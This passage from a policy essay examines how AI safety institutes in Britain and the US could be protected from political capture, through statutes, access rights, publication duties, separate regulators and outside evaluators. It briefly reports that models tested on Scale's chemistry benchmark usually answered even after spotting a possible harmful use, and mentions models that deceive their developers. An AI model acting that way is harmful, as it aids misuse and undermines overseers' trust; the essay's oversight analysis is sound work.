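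Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They typically answered about half correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use for the question. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Those results don't make the labs look good, so they are unlikely to have provided cover. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject. He also said that officials, not Scale, should analyse the results and decide what to do about them. Scale keeps the questions private.

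Scale does have interests of its own. Fenkell said the company could build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government cared about, and that would bring it more business. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so Scale is helping to write a test that the government may use on its part-owner and that owner's rivals. Nobody has reported that Meta saw the questions or that its models got special treatment, but outsiders can't check because the test is private.

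The way the results were released is also a reason for care, because Scale announced the benchmark and described its findings to the press after the White House had halted most of the institute's public reports in June. If companies can publicise work done with the institute while its own staff stay silent, the public will hear mainly the results that companies choose to release. DualChem's results were unfavourable to the models, but a later partner could announce a favourable result just as freely, with the institute's name attached.

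## Which arrangements keep an institute to its purpose?

The two most useful changes would be a law requiring labs to hand over their models for testing and another requiring the institute to publish its results. Neither Britain nor the United States has passed either. These laws would not settle who can stop a dangerous release, and a determined government could still replace the testers, so reformers have proposed other safeguards.

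| Arrangement | Failure it would prevent | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute with a protected director and budget | Abolition by announcement, or dismissal for political reasons | A poor mandate becomes hard to change |
| Legal right of access to models | A lab holding back a model | Labs give only what the law demands; the government gets routine early access to dangerous abilities |
| Duty to publish | Buried or softened findings | Help for attackers; blander reports |
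| Regulator separate from the testers | Findings that nobody acts on | A regulator that lacks the expertise to judge them |
| Evaluators outside government | Dependence on one government's goodwill | Labs choose the most lenient evaluator |

### A founding statute

A minister who creates an institute by announcement can abolish it the same way. Establishing the institute by statute would leave that decision to the legislature. The statute could also give the director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. Under that rule, Collin Burns's time at Anthropic would not have been sufficient grounds for the White House to remove him.

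A bill in the US Congress would do part of what is needed to keep the American institute to its purpose. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on 18 June with one Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. That is double its 2026 allocation but only about a quarter of the British institute's budget. The bill would only authorise the spending, so Congress would have to vote the money separately.

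Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". He proposed amendments to provide $100 million a year and to remove a cap on how many technical experts the institute could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. Babin, the committee's chairman, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the funding should perhaps be higher still, but he did not want a dispute about money to delay the bill.

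For people worried about loss of control, the best part of the bill may be an amendment from George Whitesides, a Democrat, which the committee accepted. It would require the institute to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, according to the House Science Committee Republicans' summary. The British institute's directors warned Andy Burnham in November about a similar trend, labs using AI to build their next models.

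The bill would do more for the institute's survival than for its independence. The bill's stated purpose is to "ensure continued United States leadership" in developing and evaluating AI, so passing it would make permanent the competitive aims that worry some supporters. Roll Call describes no provision that would give the director a fixed term or limit the White House's instructions to staff.

A fixed term might not hold in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will badly erode neutral oversight by independent agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. In Britain, ministers would have to obey a fixed term or persuade Parliament to change the law. A government with a large majority could change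 it quickly, though it would have to do so in public.

By November the American bill had still not passed. It must compete for Congress's time; Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow.

Supporters also have to watch what Congress might attach to the committee's bill. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft published in early June, would write the institute into law as part of a much larger package. The draft would override many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which also quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The committee's bill is a separate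 measure, and Roll Call mentions limits on state law only in connection with the draft. So a supporter can back the committee's bill without backing the draft, unless congressional leaders later merge the two.

In July Obernolte and his colleagues took the rules for frontier models out of the draft and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that large developers would have to undergo independent audits, report incidents and keep assessing catastrophic risks. The sponsors want national standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules. This is a better bargain than the one OpenAI offered in 2025, because binding federal rules would replace the state rules. It also includes the outside audits that California dropped after the veto of SB 1047. But if the federal audits were weak, states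 might not be able to strengthen them.

### A legal right to test models

British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee make the strongest official case for compulsion. They began their inquiry in October by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain the safety concerns that led them to leave. They then put this evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning the British institute and senior officials, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

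In their November report the MPs identified ten gaps. Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable. It has no legal right of access to models, no independent check on labs' safety claims, and no requirement that labs produce evidence of safety before a release. Controls on how labs train, contain and internally use models are insufficient. Labs do not have to report incidents, and nobody has the power to restrict or halt a model. Safeguards are too weak for irreversible releases, such as open models. People harmed by AI lack adequate means of redress, and whistleblowers lack protection.

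The committee makes recommendations on all ten. It wants the law to guarantee the access that now depends on goodwill, and it wants someone to have the power to stop a model. It doubts that any single law would be enough and suggests that Britain may need targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

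The gap on training and internal use may be more important than the gap on access before release. It matters so much to people worried about loss of control because a law that entitled the institute only to finished models would not cover what happens inside a lab between releases.

A British law would also have limited reach. The committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if it had done so before September 2026, when the White House asked labs to hold back new models from British testers, Anthropic would have had to break British law, defy the White House or keep its new models out of Britain. It might well have kept them out.

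Legally requiring labs to cooperate could also make them cooperate less fully. In 2025 OpenAI voluntarily gave British testers unreleased prototypes and internal policies, and met with them weekly. A lab that resented a legal demand might hand over the finished model on the last permitted day and answer no questions. A law can't make engineers helpful, but a good one would set a minimum testing period, require access to a version with reduced safeguards, and penalize obstruction.

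Compulsory access would give ministers a regular early look at tools for hacking and persuasion. Anyone worried about concentration of power should want the same law to restrict that access to testing and to require a record, which Parliament can inspect, of who used each model.

A milder option is to publicise refusals. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models, and asked the next government to identify any that had refused. Publicity needs no legislation, but its effect on developers is limited. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic said openly that it was releasing Mythos 5.1 only to some American organisations, and it still went ahead with the release.

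The British government has committed to very little. Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### A duty to publish

If the American institute had had a legal duty to publish, the White House could not have halted most of its reports just by instructing its staff. National statistics offices show how such a duty might work. They announce publication dates well in advance, so people notice if a report doesn't appear. In August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published a weak jobs report. Publishing on schedule did not protect her from dismissal, but the public had already seen the figures and could use them to judge his decision.

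An institute could publish a short account of every evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release. The account would cover what the testers examined, what they did not have time to examine, what problems they found and whether the lab had fixed them. The details of an attack could go to legislators with security clearance. The director, rather than a minister, would decide what to leave out, and would have to say that something was missing and why.

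There are good objections to a duty to publish. Attackers can learn where to try from even a brief statement that a safeguard on biological requests failed. Labs might share less with the institute. Testers who must publish everything might also avoid the experiments most likely to cause a dispute, or avoid putting their doubts in writing. The duty would work best alongside a right of access to models, because a lab could not then punish an unwelcome report by withholding its next model.

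The duty should also cover the testing agreements, because outsiders can't tell whether labs have a say over what testers publish. A House of Lords committee made a broader request in 2024. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it wanted stronger governance and transparency measures in the institute and its department to guard against regulatory capture. Another approach is to put the duty on the labs. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes a pledge to make them "release their safety data" by law. That duty would survive a halt like the American one, but labs would again be reporting on themselves.

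### Who should be able to stop a model?

The Commons committee considers the British institute "not a regulator". In its view, the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts, informed by research bodies such as the institute. This division makes sense because a tester can measure how often a model helps with a weapon but has no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable. It also protects the testing. OpenAI would probably have brought lawyers to its weekly meetings with testers in 2025 if the testers had been able to block GPT-5.

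Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a separate body. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some of AI's harms but that none coordinates the work. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the committee wants the new body to have real powers over the whole AI supply chain. Its main concerns are discrimination, privacy and redress, in cases such as sexual deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. These harms are serious and already affect many people, but a regulator responsible for all of them might have little time left for a model that deceives its developers.

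*AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) argues instead that the institute is "well positioned to become the regulator of choice" because of its technical expertise, and proposes that it enforce a ban on developing superintelligence. The argument about expertise is strong, because few people can test a frontier model well and a separate regulator would compete with the institute to hire them. If it failed to hire enough of them, its staff would have to rely on what the labs or the institute told them, and would struggle to defend a decision to halt a model if the lab challenged it in court.

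### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

People who want a separate AI regulator can point to the US Atomic Energy Commission. A 1954 law told the commission both to encourage private nuclear power and to regulate its safety. By the early 1970s, critics thought the commission's promotion of nuclear power was undermining its safety regulation. Its regulators relied on the division that developed reactors for much of their safety research. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts expressed doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work.

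Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research on energy and weapons to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. The new regulator had five members with five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to the same party.

The results were mixed. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator, which had inherited much of the old agency's staff. Others have since made the opposite complaint, that a body responsible only for safety makes reactors too slow and expensive to build. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, before his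 five-year term ended.

This history supports separating safety from promotion, but it gives much less support for separating testing from regulation, because the 1974 law gave the new regulator its own research office. Congress did not want licensing officials to depend on another agency for their facts. A British AI regulator would likewise need either its own specialists or a legal right to commission work from the institute.

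The American AI institute resembles the old commission more closely than the British one does. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business, and the institute's instructions include promoting American standards abroad. The British institute's move to the Cabinet Office partly separated testing from the job of courting AI companies, although ministers moved it for other reasons.

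The comparison has limits. In a June debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer pointed out that early nuclear innovation took place in government laboratories, while private companies are developing AI. The Atomic Energy Commission therefore understood reactors at least as well as the firms it licensed, whereas an AI regulator would start out knowing much less than the companies it oversees. Officials also have time to examine a power station, because it takes years to build and stays in one place. An AI lab, however, may release several models in a year, and nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it.

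### Evaluators outside government

If a government can divert its own institute from its purpose, an alternative is to pay private organisations to do the testing. The usual problem is that the lab chooses and pays the tester. In a Federation of American Scientists proposal, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh recommend a federal clearinghouse to act as an intermediary between labs and auditors. Officials would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, and labs that opted in would pay a fee to the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would then assign an auditor to each audit, so a firm would gain nothing by being known as lenient.

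The assignment rule is the best part of the plan. The fee is weaker because it is optional, and the labs that most need an audit are the least likely to volunteer. The clearinghouse would also answer to the same politicians as the American institute. An administration hostile to one lab could send it the harshest auditor, or withdraw accreditation from an auditor that had embarrassed a lab it favored. Garcia and Singh want Congress to give federal agencies a meaningful role in overseeing auditors, and that role would also need protection from political interference.

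The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the public authority becomes too weak to supervise private inspectors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, never had enough engineers to check everything itself and has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

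Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had not told the agency about problems they knew of, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts after Boeing objected. Congress still let company employees act for the FAA but tightened the rules. The FAA now has to approve these employees, companies face penalties for pressuring them, and manufacturers have to disclose more about safety-critical systems. Even after these changes, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, and the FAA sent more of its own inspectors into Boeing's factories.

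The clearinghouse would avoid one of these faults, since its auditors would not work for the company they examined. But the FAA's main failure was losing track of what others were checking on its behalf. If the government closed its own institute and relied on auditors, it would soon employ nobody who could tell a good audit from a bad one. Private evaluators therefore work better as a supplement to an institute than as a replacement.

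AI testing is harder to control than aircraft testing. The FAA could refuse to certify the 737 MAX and could ground it afterwards, but neither institute can block a model's release or withdraw it afterwards. Aircraft engineers also work to detailed standards built up over decades of accidents. AI auditors do not yet agree on what a safe result looks like, so even an honest and independent auditor may pass a dangerous model.

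### A wider job for the British institute

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute should depend less on early access and help build a British industry of private AI testers. Other governments and companies already use Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations, and it could become the standard tool. The institute could also define the tests that AI systems must pass before running essential services, and the national accreditation body could certify firms able to carry out those tests. The institute could also research ways to verify what AI systems are and to trace what AI agents do.

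Work of this kind would have continued when Washington interrupted access in September 2026. It would also make the institute useful to countries that trust neither the United States nor China. But an institute with a duty to help an industry grow would have a milder form of the conflict the Atomic Energy Commission had in both promoting and regulating nuclear power. If it reported that a leading British testing firm did shoddy work, it would damage the export business it was supposed to build.

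Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical staff and say the institute should avoid work such as funding research. Many supporters would disagree, because the £27 million in alignment grants was among the most valuable things the institute did to address the risks they worry about.

They also recommend a partnership with ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and took a lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called Clifford's plan to keep both the ARIA and Anthropic posts "a clear conflict of interest". The institute would need to address this concern before it let ARIA help choose its research.

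### Conditions on money and advice

Supporters can't write statutes, but they can attach conditions to their help. A foundation that contributes to a fund like the Alignment Project could require the institute to publish the research results and explain why it chose each project. An adviser could join a board on the understanding that they may publish their disagreements.

Such conditions tend to weaken over time. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Holden Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board, but he left in 2021, before ChatGPT made the company far more powerful. A supporter has the most influence before the money arrives, so conditions should last as long as the work the money funds.

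Conditions also raise a problem of legitimacy. In 2023, critics complained that wealthy donors had too much influence over AI policy. If a foundation may attach conditions to its gift, so may OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. A donor who asks for more work on a favourite threat model is openly steering research, as supporters fear labs do in private. The safest conditions are public and concern procedure, such as a promise to publish the results, whatever they are.

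Outside supporters cannot attach conditions to most of the institutes' work, because taxpayers provide the core budgets and ministers who dislike an adviser's terms can find another adviser.

### Warning signs agreed in advance

People get used to gradual change. A tester who would have refused a job at an institute that never publishes may stay at one that publishes a little less every year. Supporters who write down warning signs beforehand can check the institute against them later. Onwurah asked for a rule of this kind when she wrote to the government about Clifford. She asked whether any conflict of interest would be too serious to manage by having the person step aside from certain decisions.

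Simple rules for withdrawing support would have worked badly in 2026. If supporters of the American institute had agreed to withdraw after six months without a published model assessment, the rule would still not have applied by early December. The White House halted most reports in June, a serious loss of openness, but the institute published its assessment of Kimi K3 in July. If British supporters had agreed to withdraw when testers went 30 days without access to a major new model, they would have left at the start of October, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Washington dropped its request about ten days after that.

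A warning sign is therefore more useful as a reason to demand an explanation than as an automatic trigger for withdrawing support. Supporters could agree to ask questions, in public if necessary, when reports stop, when an official removes a director without a good reason, or when a lab cites the institute's tests to argue against a binding law. They could set a deadline for the answer and then decide what to do. An order to change a finding has hardly any innocent explanation, so supporters could withdraw after one confirmed case.

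The main weakness of this approach is that supporters outside the institute may miss the most important signs. The American institute's staff would probably know first if the White House asked for changes to a draft, and they may not be free to say so.

### Spreading support over several evaluators

A foundation or researcher can also support several organisations at once. If one loses access or comes under political pressure, the others can carry on. Several evaluators can check one another's results, as happened with the estimates of how fast models are learning to hack. The British institute similarly planned to have METR review the hacking test that went wrong in July 2026.

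Spreading support has drawbacks. Skilled testers are scarce, so five small teams may each lack the people to test a model properly in the week before a launch. Labs can also play evaluators off against one another by giving early access to the friendliest. Private evaluators can't run tests that need secret knowledge of weapons.

The evaluators may be less independent of one another than they look. Many of their staff trained at the same labs and non-profits, and much of the philanthropic money comes from one foundation, now called Coefficient Giving. If these people share a mistaken threat model, supporting more of their organisations won't correct it. A supporter who wants a wider range of views might fund a university group, or computer security specialists with no ties to the AI safety movement.

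### When should staff stay, and when should they leave?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that an organisation can get worse when people leave it. One example was Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by truck. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest. An institute could lose its most careful testers in the same way.

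Staying also carries a risk. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, wrote in 1968 that officials with doubts about the Vietnam War often kept quiet in meetings to preserve their influence for more important decisions. He called this the effectiveness trap. A tester might similarly accept a softened paragraph about one model to stay involved in testing the next, then do the same again.

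A reasonable rule is for testers to stay when their priorities change but leave if they are ordered to be dishonest. A government may tell them to spend more time on cyberattack risks, and those who disagree can argue for something else while doing useful work. If a manager tells them to report a result they know to be false, they should refuse in writing, and resign if the order stands. Cases between these are harder, such as when officials won't publish a true report. A tester then has a good reason to stay as long as someone with the power to act, such as a minister or a congressional committee, still receives the full result.

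People who do leave have more effect if they leave together and explain why. In November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit after its board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within a week. Their threat was strong because OpenAI could not have operated without them and Microsoft had offered them jobs. But a government annoyed by an institute's findings might be happy to see the institute's testers leave.

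Secrecy also makes it hard for testers to explain a resignation. Someone who resigns over a classified finding may be able to say only that they disagreed with a decision, so the public learns almost nothing. Legislators could give testers a lawful way to take a suppressed finding to members of Parliament or Congress with security clearance. Testers could then report the problem without resigning first.
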